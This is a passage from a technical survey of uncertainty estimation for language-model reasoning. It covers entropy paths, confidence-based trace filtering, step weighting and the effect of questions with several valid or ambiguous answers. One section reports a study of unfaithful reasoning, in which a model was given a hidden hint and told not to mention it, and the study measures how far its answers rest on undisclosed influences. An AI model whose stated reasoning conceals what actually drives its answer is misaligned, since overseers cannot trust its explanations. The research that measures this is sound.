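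In two reasoning traces, Qwen3 answers two versions of a question about how much more likely one result with a die is than another. In both, the model correctly computes the probabilities as 50% and 25% and considers whether "how much more likely" means the difference or the ratio. It chooses the difference in one trace and gives the expected answer, 25%, but chooses the ratio in the other and gives 200%. In the wrong trace, token uncertainty rises to about 2.4 times its local average where the model chooses the ratio. But uncertainty also peaks in the correct trace where the model chooses the difference, so a peak seems to mark a decision rather than an error. The largest peaks came at structural boundaries, such as the heading "Final Answer".

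### The shape of the entropy path

Next-token entropy includes doubt about wording. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, measures only doubt about the final answer, as follows:

1. The model writes one solution with almost no randomness, and a program splits it into steps.
2. After each step, the model completes the solution five times from that point, with more randomness and at most 150 tokens each time.
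3. The program extracts the five final answers and computes the entropy of their shares.

Zhao calls a path monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. Suppose one solution has entropies of 0.95, 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and another has 0.95, 0, 0.67 and 0. In both, entropy falls by 0.95 nats in total, but only the first path is monotone. In the second, all five completions agree, then split three to two, then agree again.

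In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, 68.8% of the solutions with monotone entropy paths were correct, compared with 46.8% of the others. The total fall in entropy had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). Zhao concludes that the shape of the path matters but the size of the fall does not. This is likely because a large fall requires a high starting entropy, which suggests a hard problem, as well as a lower final entropy, which suggests a settled answer. On an easy problem that the model can answer from the outset, entropy starts low and can fall only slightly.

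The pilot is weak evidence for this conclusion. Its overall accuracy was 63%, but the same model got about 89% right when Zhao ran all 1,319 GSM8K problems. A random sample of 300 is very unlikely to differ that much by chance, so something else about the two runs probably differed. The accuracy gap between monotone and other paths was 22 percentage points in the pilot, 11.5 on the full set, and 33 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Zhao reports the correlation for the total fall only for the pilot.

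*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated the study with four models on both full test sets, using preregistered hypotheses and analysis. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gaps were similar to Zhao's, at 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500. The total fall was again uncorrelated with correctness on GSM8K (−0.02), but the correlation was 0.41 on MATH-500. The model is rarely sure of its answer when it starts a competition problem, so the total fall on MATH-500 probably depends mostly on how uncertain the model is at the end.

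The next table gives the AUROC of four ways to summarise the path, with GSM8K before the slash and MATH-500 after it.

| Model | Monotone or not | Number of rises | Final entropy | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.73 |
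| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.76 |

A yes-or-no flag is at a disadvantage here because it cannot rank solutions within either group. The number of rises can, but the final entropy still does better in seven of the eight cases. The entropy at the end therefore seems to matter more than how it changed along the way. Part of this advantage arises because Cochran takes the majority answer of the last five completions as the model's answer and computes the final entropy from the same five. On 100 MATH-500 problems, labelling the answer in the original solution instead lowered the AUROC of the final entropy from 0.77 to 0.70, while that of the number of rises stayed at 0.66.

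The monotone flag is of little use for the reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, because only 1.3% of its GSM8K paths and 0.6% of its MATH-500 paths were monotone. Cochran's 600-token limit cut off many of the model's traces, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 34%. Its high figures for final entropy may partly reflect which traces finished within the limit.

Comparing separate solutions may also use fewer tokens. In the pilot, Zhao's method used about 1,500 tokens per problem. When the model answered only the 73.7% of problems that ranked highest, 68.8% of those answers were right. Ranking by agreement among three complete solutions used 831 tokens and gave 70.6% accuracy at the same coverage. The difference in accuracy is too small to be sure which method ranks better, but there is little reason to use more tokens for the entropy path.

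### Longer traces and lower confidence

Longer solutions have more chances for the entropy to rise. In Zhao's pilot, 81% of solutions with at most three steps were monotone, compared with 65% of those with six or more. Ranking solutions from shortest to longest did about as well as ranking them by shape, as measured by the error rate averaged over different levels of coverage. The monotone flag still predicted correctness after Zhao adjusted for length, and in Cochran's study it did so in six of eight cases.

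Length also explains another of Zhao's findings, that the ECE of token probabilities rises from 0.19 at the first step to 0.31 at the eighth. Average confidence stayed near 0.81 at every step, but the later steps cover a different set of problems, since only long solutions have an eighth step, and only about half of those were right. The rising ECE therefore doesn't show that the model grew more confident as it reasoned.

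Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.80 on GSM8K from the first 300 tokens of a trace, and suggest that a system could catch errors early. But the solutions in Zhao's pilot averaged 235 tokens, so for an ordinary model the first 300 tokens may cover the whole solution.

The most widely discussed use of token uncertainty inside traces is DeepConf, a method for majority voting that *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced. It aims to leave out bad traces, or to stop them before they waste tokens. Its basic quantity is the token confidence

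cₜ = −(1/k) · Σ ln pₜ(j), summed over the k most likely tokens j at position t

DeepConf calculates token confidence as the negative average log-probability of the k most likely tokens at each position. It is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, and an even split gives 0.69. DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and can score the trace by its lowest window. Other versions use the average of the lowest tenth of the windows, or only the end of the trace.

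With finished traces, DeepConf keeps the top 10% or the top 90% by confidence and weights each vote by the trace's confidence. It can also work during generation, using a few complete traces to set a threshold and then stopping any new trace whose window average falls below it. It stops sampling when the votes agree sufficiently or the budget runs out.

Mallappa (2026) argues in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* that the lowest-window score mostly measures how long a trace is. The study uses 16 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. It computes the AUROC separately for each problem, so differences in difficulty between problems cannot affect the result. This requires problems with both right and wrong answers, which leaves 31 from MATH-500 and 96 from GSM8K.

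To remove the effect of trace length, Mallappa subtracts each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length, fits a line that predicts the centered score from the centered log length, and keeps the residuals.

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| DeepConf, lowest window | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepConf, length removed | 0.49 | 0.52 |

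After this adjustment, DeepConf's signal is no longer measurable. A small effect could remain, since the 95% intervals run from 0.37 to 0.61 on MATH-500 and from 0.46 to 0.58 on GSM8K.

The cause is largely mathematical, since a longer series has more windows and its lowest one therefore tends to be lower. If token confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging over 2,048 tokens would shrink the variation by a factor of about 45, and the minimum would hardly depend on length. In practice confidence drifts slowly, and averaging doesn't remove the drift. Mallappa checked this within individual MATH-500 traces. As the section examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in the lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

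On GSM8K the explanation is different, because 75% of the answered traces are shorter than one window. For those traces, the score is the average confidence over the whole trace, which also falls with length. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) cuts the window to 64 tokens for such problems. In the audit, shorter windows helped on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K, and no filter did better than trace length on either dataset.

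Controlling for length may remove part of the uncertainty signal, because a model may write a long trace when it is still undecided. Low confidence may then be part of what makes the trace long. The audit cannot rule this out, but it does show that, for this model, the lowest-window score adds no predictive information beyond the token count, which requires no extra computation.

After the adjustment, confidence still fluctuated slightly more from token to token in wrong traces, and a score based on this fluctuation had an AUROC of about 0.55. Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered within about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong traces, though wrong traces contained somewhat more of these words. Like the peaks in the dice example, the dips seem to mark reconsideration, which can lead to a right or wrong answer.

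It is less clear whether uncertainty helps filter traces. On MATH-500, voting among only the most confident traces gave 89% to 92% accuracy, against 92% for a vote of all 16. No filter could have gained more than half a point, because at least one trace was right on only 92.5% of the problems. GSM8K left more room, with a vote at 91% and a ceiling of 98%, but filtering gave 88% to 93% with no consistent gain. For saving tokens, sampling fewer traces worked at least as well as stopping uncertain ones early. With half the tokens on MATH-500, it gave 90.0%, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule.

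DeepConf's own tests used harder competition problems and a pool of 4,096 traces for each, so the audit doesn't show that filtering fails under those conditions. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that DeepConf-style scores barely changed the result of a vote among 128 traces, except when the filter kept only 10%, and that this 10% setting performed worse than it had in the original. It suggests that the number of traces matters, because keeping 10% of 128 traces leaves 13 votes, while the original kept about 51 of 512.

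The audit does not directly test uncertainty profiles either. A profile does not rely on a minimum that falls as traces get longer, and Grünefeld and colleagues compare traces across problems, where token uncertainty may also reflect difficulty. But they report no length baseline. A line fitted over token positions is flatter when the same fall in uncertainty takes more tokens, so its slope may partly measure length too.

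### Weighting the steps

All of these scores treat every token alike, although uncertainty about a number in a calculation matters more than uncertainty about whether to write "so" or "thus". CoT-UQ, a 2025 method, tries to correct this. The model reasons in steps, extracts keywords from each step in response to a further prompt, and rates each keyword's importance to the final answer. The score combines the keywords' token probabilities, weighted by importance.

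Suppose a trace has two keywords: an intermediate result with a probability of 0.6 and an importance of 9, and a noun with a probability of 0.95 and an importance of 1. Their plain average is 0.78, but the average weighted by importance is 0.64, much closer to the intermediate result's 0.6. The weights are only as good as the model's assessment of its own reasoning, and a mistaken step written with high probability still appears reliable.

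Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainUQ*, bring in a second model to check the steps. Their method works on a single trace:

1. The model writes its reasoning, which a program splits into separate claims and a conclusion.
2. A small trained network reads the hidden states, with the tokens of the conclusion marked, and outputs a raw confidence.
3. A larger judge model decides whether each claim is supported by the source text, consistent with earlier steps and useful for the conclusion.
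4. A calibrator adjusts the raw confidence using these verdicts, the token probabilities and the difference between the hidden states of the reasoning and those of the conclusion.

The last step blends two estimates, one from the raw confidence alone (s₁) and one that also uses the evidence from the reasoning (s₂):

s = α · s₂ + (1 − α) · s₁

The weight α varies with s₂ and is larger where the evidence was reliable on held-out questions. A final curve adjusts the blended values to match the observed share of correct answers.

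Yu and colleagues trained the network for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and also tested it on three other datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the AUROC of the network, the best of four other trained methods, and the average token entropy.

| Dataset | ChainUQ | Best other trained method | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
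| MuSiQue | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| StrategyQA | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| bAbI | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Yu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 3.1%, which matches a comparison with one baseline, UHead. Against the best baseline on each dataset, the gain is about 1.8%. These figures also appear to describe the raw confidence, before the verdicts on the steps are taken into account, so they are little evidence of the value of checking the reasoning. Token entropy, averaged over the response, was no better than chance on any of the four datasets.

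The calibrator's results look stronger. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.011, compared with 0.020 for a standard curve fitted to the raw confidence. This is the 45% reduction that Yu and colleagues highlight. The Brier score fell from 0.157 to 0.049. Their ECE counts a 10% chance of being right as 90% confidence that the answer is wrong, so it isn't comparable with the values in earlier sections.

However, the judge that checks the steps also decides whether the final answer is right on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and bAbI, so the calibrator may be learning to predict the judge's answer labels from its step labels. StrategyQA avoids this problem because its yes-or-no answers are graded by exact matching, and there the Brier score fell only from 0.111 to 0.109. A system with access to a capable judge could also ask it directly whether the answer is right.

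### Unfaithful reasoning

Checking the steps can help only if the answer depends on them. A trace is unfaithful when the model's answer relies on something other than the reasoning it presents. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) use a language model to map which steps logically support which others. They then measure how the answer's probabilities depend on the earlier text. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the share of that dependence that comes from outside the supporting steps.

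In a test of the measure, Qwen3-30B received its own earlier answer, was told that an expert considered it correct, and was instructed not to mention this. The unfaithful share for the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2.

Across five models and three datasets, less faithful answers had higher token entropy, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. This correlation may come partly from how faithfulness is measured. If the supporting steps already make the answer almost certain, the rest of the trace can do little to change it, so both the entropy and the unfaithful dependence are low.

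Unfaithfulness had no consistent link with correctness. The results for Qwen3-30B convert to an AUROC of 0.44 on both maths sets and 0.63 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step factual questions. On the maths problems, wrong answers were if anything slightly more faithful. High entropy at the answer can therefore reflect how the model reached the answer without showing that the answer is wrong.

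Liu and colleagues also removed every step that did not lead to the answer and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Such steps include abandoned alternatives, and Yoon and colleagues found that removing this kind of text made stated confidence less accurate. Abandoned alternatives may therefore contribute more to accurate confidence than to correct answers.

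## Experiments that vary the number of valid answers

In most experiments on written reasoning, each question had one right answer. When several answers are valid, entropy can in theory rise even if the model makes no error. Four research groups have measured how much this harms uncertainty scores. Their results range from almost no harm to scores little better than chance, mainly because the groups asked the models for different things and graded the replies against different targets.

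### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* has the cleanest design. It compares scores on matched versions of the same question, starting from 592 factual questions in MAQA, Yang and colleagues' dataset of questions with several answers. GPT-5 rewrote each question in three ways. The single-answer version adds a clue that fits only one of the valid answers, chosen at random. The multiple-answer version asks for any one of the valid answers. The ambiguous version is the single-answer question with a detail needed to answer it removed.

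| Version | Question | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Which faction fought for King Charles I in the English Civil War? | Royalists |
| Several valid answers | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | Royalists or Parliamentarians |
| Ambiguous | Which faction fought for the king in that war? | Asking which war |

(Only the middle question comes from the dataset. The other two are inventions that follow the same recipe.)

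Human annotators then checked every question. They edited 218 of the ambiguous questions, 67 of the single-answer questions and 48 of the questions with several answers. GPT-5 had the most trouble making questions ambiguous, because it tended to remove too much or too little context. After the annotators dropped every question with a rejected version, 539 triplets remained.

Five models answered all 1,617 questions in one sentence each, and GPT-5 judged the replies. The table gives the average PRR over the five models for five of the 16 scores. Ambiguous questions appear only mixed with the others, because nearly all replies to them count as wrong, which would leave too few correct replies to rank above the wrong ones.

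| Score | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer + ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Consistency | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, all 16 scores ranked replies less well when several answers were valid. Ranking performance fell from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy. It fell further, from 0.644 to 0.392, for Semantic Density, which did best on questions with one answer. Semantic Density measures how much of the sampled probability lies close in meaning to the model's main reply, so a different but equally valid reply lowers the score.

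Stated confidence fell most, from 0.611 to 0.262, even though it does not depend directly on how much the samples vary. The model receives the question and its own reply, then outputs a probability that the reply is correct. Models may treat "correct" as meaning the one expected answer, but the experiment does not test this.

### Stronger models lose more

The averages hide large differences between models.

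| Model | Accuracy: one answer | Several | Semantic entropy, PRR: one answer | Several | Stated confidence, PRR: one answer | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
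| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.855 | 0.295 |

Semantic entropy's performance hardly changed for Qwen and improved slightly for the smaller Llama. Seven of the 16 scores improved for Qwen, but by no more than 0.064. The two strongest models account for almost 90% of the total fall in semantic entropy's performance. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a small model may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while a large model may have learned several and alternate between them.

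Labeling errors may explain part of the fall in the large models. These models were less accurate when several answers were valid, although giving a correct answer should then be easier. A large model is more likely to name a valid answer that is missing from the reference list, and the judge would mark that reply wrong. The human check of the judge might not reveal such gaps. The judge and a human annotator agreed on 99.3% of 150 replies to questions with several valid answers, but those replies came from the three smaller models, and the annotator followed the same rules as the judge. Accuracy may also have dropped because the clues in the single-answer versions made those questions easier.

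The large models also made few errors. GPT-4.1 got 28 single-answer questions wrong and 44 with several answers, so its figures are imprecise. The AUROC of the larger Llama's semantic entropy fell from 0.85 on single-answer questions (62 errors) to 0.65 on questions with several answers (83 errors), a drop too big to be chance.

An appendix repeats the test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, two newer reasoning models. They don't expose token probabilities, so the appendix covers only five scores. The PRR of the average similarity between samples fell from 0.69 to 0.27 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.62 to 0.18 for GPT-5.6. The PRR of stated confidence fell from 0.63 to 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.21 for GPT-5.6. Counting the distinct meanings among the samples was slightly worse than random for GPT-5.6, at −0.03. If these models make as few errors as GPT-4.1, the exact values mean little, but PRR fell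 in all ten comparisons.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the labelling problem. Its dataset, MACE, has 12,000 questions from six areas such as awards, political offices and rivers. Each question has exactly one, two, four or six right answers, and any of them is accepted. In one template, a right answer is any person who received a given award between two given years, so widening the range adds right answers without changing the topic. Ten experts checked the underlying facts and filled in missing ones.

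The next table shows how the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B and its average confidence, both in percent, changed with the number of right answers.

| | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 6 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, as a confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Perplexity, as a confidence | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
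| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

The model became more accurate as the number of valid answers grew, but its confidence fell on every measure. Consistency was three points above accuracy when a question had one valid answer and 26 points below when it had six.

Lower confidence harms the ranking only when it falls more on some questions than on others, which can happen when the questions have different numbers of right answers. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model answers two questions 20 times each and is right 18 times on both. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it answers acetaminophen 18 times, which gives that answer a consistency of 0.9. Asked for a headache drug, it answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times, so acetaminophen gets only 0.3. If a wrong answer to a third question appeared in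 eight of 20 replies, it would get 0.4 and rank above acetaminophen, even though acetaminophen is a correct answer to the headache question.

The drop in AUROC on MACE was moderate. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC of consistency fell from 0.80 on single-answer questions to 0.75 on a mixture of all four kinds. Semantic entropy fell from 0.79 to 0.73 and perplexity from 0.81 to 0.74. One method, which shows the model several candidate answers and then asks how confident it is in one of them, hardly changed, going from 0.67 to 0.66. But even on the mixture, it ranked answers less well than consistency did.

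Model size mattered here too. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, average consistency fell by 15 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 points in the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues found that larger models gave a probability above 0.1 to more distinct answers, and that the gap widened as the number of right answers grew. This supports the idea that a model's scores get worse because it knows more of the valid answers.

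### Ambiguous questions and misplaced confidence

When several answers are valid, correct replies get high uncertainty scores, similar to those of wrong replies. Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error. The model tends to interpret the question the same way every time, so the score is low even though the model should have asked what the user meant. For Gemma, *Why Don't You Know?* found lower uncertainty scores on replies to ambiguous questions than on wrong replies to clear ones.

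Suppose a user asks when "that building" was built without saying which one, and a model answers 1889 all ten times, as if the question were about the Eiffel Tower. The semantic entropy is zero. When asked to name a faction in the English Civil War, the same model answers Royalists five times and Parliamentarians five times. Both answers are correct, but the entropy is 0.69 nats. A system that only shows answers with entropy below 0.5 nats would show the date and withhold the faction. If the threshold were raised to 0.7, the system would show the faction, but it would still show the date.

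The five models asked for clarification or declined to answer in only 23 of 2,695 cases, probably in part because the prompt restricted them to the answer with no extra text. Any answer to an ambiguous question is labeled wrong, even if it fits what the user meant.

The confidence that some models state when asked can reflect this kind of doubt. On the mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions, stated confidence had the highest PRR of all 16 scores for Qwen and the larger Llama, at 0.53 for both. For GPT-4.1, its PRR fell from 0.855 without the ambiguous questions to 0.305 with them.

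An older study graded ambiguous questions more generously and came to a more favourable result. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, wanted to know when PaLM, a Google model from 2022, should abstain. They separated doubt about what a question means from doubt about its answer. If d is one reading of the question q, the probability of an answer a is

P(a | q) = Σ P(d | q) · P(a | d), summed over the readings d

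This has the same form as the sum over reasoning traces, but the sum is over readings of the question. Cole and colleagues therefore used a prompt that showed PaLM how to write out one reading of an ambiguous question before answering it. They then compared the likelihood of the generated text with repetition, which is the share of ten samples that exactly match the model's main answer.

The table gives the AUROC of both scores and the coverage, which is the largest share of questions a system can answer while staying at least 80% accurate. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM tuned to follow instructions.

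| Model and score | Clear questions: AUROC | Coverage | AmbigQA: AUROC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, likelihood | 0.84 | 44% | 0.73 | 17% |
| PaLM, repetition | 0.83 | 45% | 0.82 | 26% |
| Flan-PaLM, likelihood | 0.83 | 71% | 0.70 | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM, repetition | 0.80 | 71% | 0.79 | 53% |

On clear questions from Natural Questions, likelihood predicted correct answers at least as well as repetition. On AmbigQA, likelihood did much worse, while repetition hardly changed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to likelihood, because the written-out readings vary in length and wording, and this changes the probability of the text for reasons unrelated to the answer.

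Cole and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fitted any reading of the question. Under that rule, a model that always picks the same reading and answers it correctly deserves high confidence, and a score based on how often its answers repeat will be high. *Why Don't You Know?* would count all of those answers as wrong. How well agreement between samples predicts a correct answer to an ambiguous question therefore depends on whether the user would accept an answer to any reading.

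The same scores were almost useless for detecting whether a question was ambiguous. The best of them classified 58% of the AmbigQA questions correctly, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. Cole and colleagues suspect that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous out of context. For example, "Where is the World Cup going to be?" usually asks for a country, but a fan who lives in that country may want to know the cities.

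### Asking for the whole list

The original version of MAQA asks for all the answers at once, and consistency predicted correctness almost as well there as on single-answer questions. The dataset has 2,042 questions: 642 factual, 400 in maths and 1,000 that test common sense. Each common-sense item lists 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions and asks which have the answer yes. Yang and colleagues took the single-answer questions from NQ-Open, GSM8K and StrategyQA. Because these aren't matched versions of the MAQA questions, the comparison controls for difficulty less well than the triplets do.

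The table gives the average AUROC. Entropy here is the entropy of the next-token distribution at the start of an answer.

| Score | Facts: one answer | List | Maths: one answer | List | Common sense: one answer | List | Average: one answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.749 | 0.682 | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.541 | 0.664 | 0.612 |
| Consistency | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.645 | 0.658 | 0.787 | 0.781 |
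| Stated confidence | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.594 |

The averages for entropy and consistency cover partly different models, but the pattern is the same on the three models they share, where entropy's average fell from 0.68 to 0.61 and consistency's from 0.78 to 0.77. On the factual questions, the drop in consistency's average came entirely from Qwen1.5-7B, whose score fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Without that model, the average would have risen from 0.81 to 0.83.

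Consistency still predicts correctness because a model asked for the whole list doesn't have to choose among valid answers. A model that has learned both factions in the English Civil War may alternate between them when asked for one, but it will name both every time when asked for all. Its lists then differ mostly in the items it is uncertain about.

Yang and colleagues also judged correctness differently for the two scores. They computed entropy for each item on a list and marked each item right or wrong. They computed consistency for the whole list and counted the list as right if more than half of its items were right, so a list of four names with one mistake passed. When they required every item to be right, too few lists passed for a useful test. The result therefore does not show that consistency can detect a single wrong item in a mostly correct list.

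Consistency predicted whether a list was complete. With recall (the share of all valid answers that the list contains) as the target, consistency had an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama-3-8B on factual questions from Natural Questions. On 50 questions with about 33 answers each, the AUROC was 0.90.

Entropy still predicts correctness less well when the model writes a list, because the model has to choose which item to write next. As the number of valid answers grew, the highest token probability at the start of right answers fell, but the sum of the five highest barely changed, so the probability had spread over a few likely candidates. The choice of what order to list the items in adds to this spread. When Yang and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to start with the most probable and common answers, the AUROC of entropy on the 50 questions with very long lists rose from 0.60 to 0.79.

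They also tested Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA, where a question has several answers because it has several readings. Entropy fell only from 0.79 to 0.76 there, compared with 0.81 to 0.70 on the factual part of MAQA. This seems to be because the model tended to settle on one reading, even when told that the question had several answers. For example, when asked which religion has the most followers in Africa, it answered with a list of two words for Christianity.

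### Distance from a reference distribution

Tomov and colleagues report the worst results. They tested each score against epistemic uncertainty (the divergence from a reference distribution) instead of the correctness of a reply. They built the reference distributions from English Wikipedia in four steps:

1. A language model rephrases each question to ask for one answer and picks out a keyword, such as the subject of the question.
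2. A search through 65 million passages finds those that contain both the keyword and one of the valid answers.
3. Another language model checks that each passage really states the fact. A passage that calls Steve Jobs the CEO of Apple, for example, does not count as evidence that he founded it.
4. The number of remaining passages for each answer, divided by the total, gives its share in the reference distribution.

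For the essential components of the fire triangle, the counts were 32 for fuel, 31 for heat and 25 for oxygen, a nearly even split. Tomov and colleagues dropped a question if any of its valid answers had no passage, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They named the resulting datasets MAQA* and AmbigQA*. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions and led to similar results.

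The measure of success is concordance, the chance that the question with the higher uncertainty score in a pair also has the higher divergence. As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5. Across six models, the concordance of semantic entropy was 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where every question has one answer. It was 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA* and 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA*, where many questions have one dominant answer. On MAQA*, probes of the hidden state did slightly better, at 0.56 to 0.65, and disagreement within an ensemble of three models was at chance. On questions whose valid answers were most evenly spread, the concordance of many scores fell below 0.5, meaning that higher uncertainty scores tended to go with lower divergence.

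Larger models again lost more, as these concordances for semantic entropy in the Gemma 3 family show.

| Model size | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The smallest model often can't produce any of the valid answers and its guesses vary widely, so high entropy still goes with wrong answers. The largest model can produce more of the valid answers, and its entropy depends more on how many there are. A developer who tested these models only on TriviaQA would conclude that semantic entropy works better for larger models.

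Unlike their base versions, models tuned to follow instructions usually gave the same answer in every sample, even to questions with several valid answers. Those replies may all be correct, but their distribution is far from the reference distribution. Tomov and colleagues assigned a probability of 0.01 to any valid answer that never appeared in the samples, which kept the divergence between the two distributions finite.

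### Which result fits which use

The same replies can look good or bad depending on the target. In an invented example, three models name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and the reference distribution is an even split between the two.

| Model | Replies | Entropy | Share of replies that are right | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% Royalists, 10% Parliamentarians | 0.33 | 100% | 0.51 |
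| B | 50% Royalists, 50% Parliamentarians | 0.69 | 100% | 0 |
| C | 50% Royalists, 50% Jacobites | 0.69 | 50% | 1.96 |

If the goal is to predict whether an answer is correct, entropy correctly ranks A as safer than C but does not separate B from C. If the goal is to predict whether an answer matches the reference, entropy also ranks A and B in the wrong order. If the question asks for both factions, A and B will each name the same two every time, and comparing their lists will correctly show no reason for doubt.

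The measured results follow the same order. The next table shows them on one scale, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing. The values from *Why Don't You Know?* are averages over its five models. Those from Wang and colleagues are for Llama-3.1-70B, and those from Tomov and colleagues are average concordances on TriviaQA and MAQA*.

| Study | Request | Target | Score | One answer | Several |
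|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The whole list | More than half the list is right | Consistency | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | Any one answer | The reply is right | Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.73 (mixed) |
| *Why Don't You Know?* | Any one answer | The reply is right | Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Tomov and colleagues | Any one answer | The distribution matches the reference | Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 |

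The last two studies are easier to compare because both took questions from MAQA, rephrased them to ask for one answer, and tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B. Semantic entropy predicted whether a reply was right with an AUROC of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.76, respectively. It predicted the divergence from the reference with a concordance of 0.54, 0.53 and 0.55. The studies selected questions differently and used different sampling settings, but the main reason for the gap is probably that semantic entropy was used to predict different things.

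MAQA tests requests for every valid answer, such as all the side effects of a drug. Comparing several complete lists is a reasonable check for these requests, as long as an occasional wrong item does little harm. MACE and the triplets cover the case where a user wants just one of several valid answers, such as a headache remedy that works. Semantic entropy still helps in that case, but it will flag many good replies and may help very little with the strongest models. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC of semantic entropy on questions with several valid answers was 0.62.

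The near-chance results on MAQA* matter when a model needs to reproduce a range of answers, such as when simulating a population's survey responses. They are not evidence that semantic entropy fails to catch wrong replies.

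## Different wordings of one answer: effects on the score and on the correctness label

Even when a question has only one right answer, a model can word it in many ways. Varied wording can raise the uncertainty score even when the model reliably answers correctly, and it can cause a grading program to mark a right answer wrong. If both errors depend on the same feature of a reply, such as its length, the score can appear to predict correctness when it does not.

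### What grouping by meaning gained

Semantic entropy groups replies that mean the same thing, so differences in wording don't affect the score. In the first tests, in 2023, Kuhn and colleagues found that it ranked answers to TriviaQA questions better than plain entropy did, and that the gain increased with model size. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported a gain of 0.10 in AUROC for answers about a sentence long.

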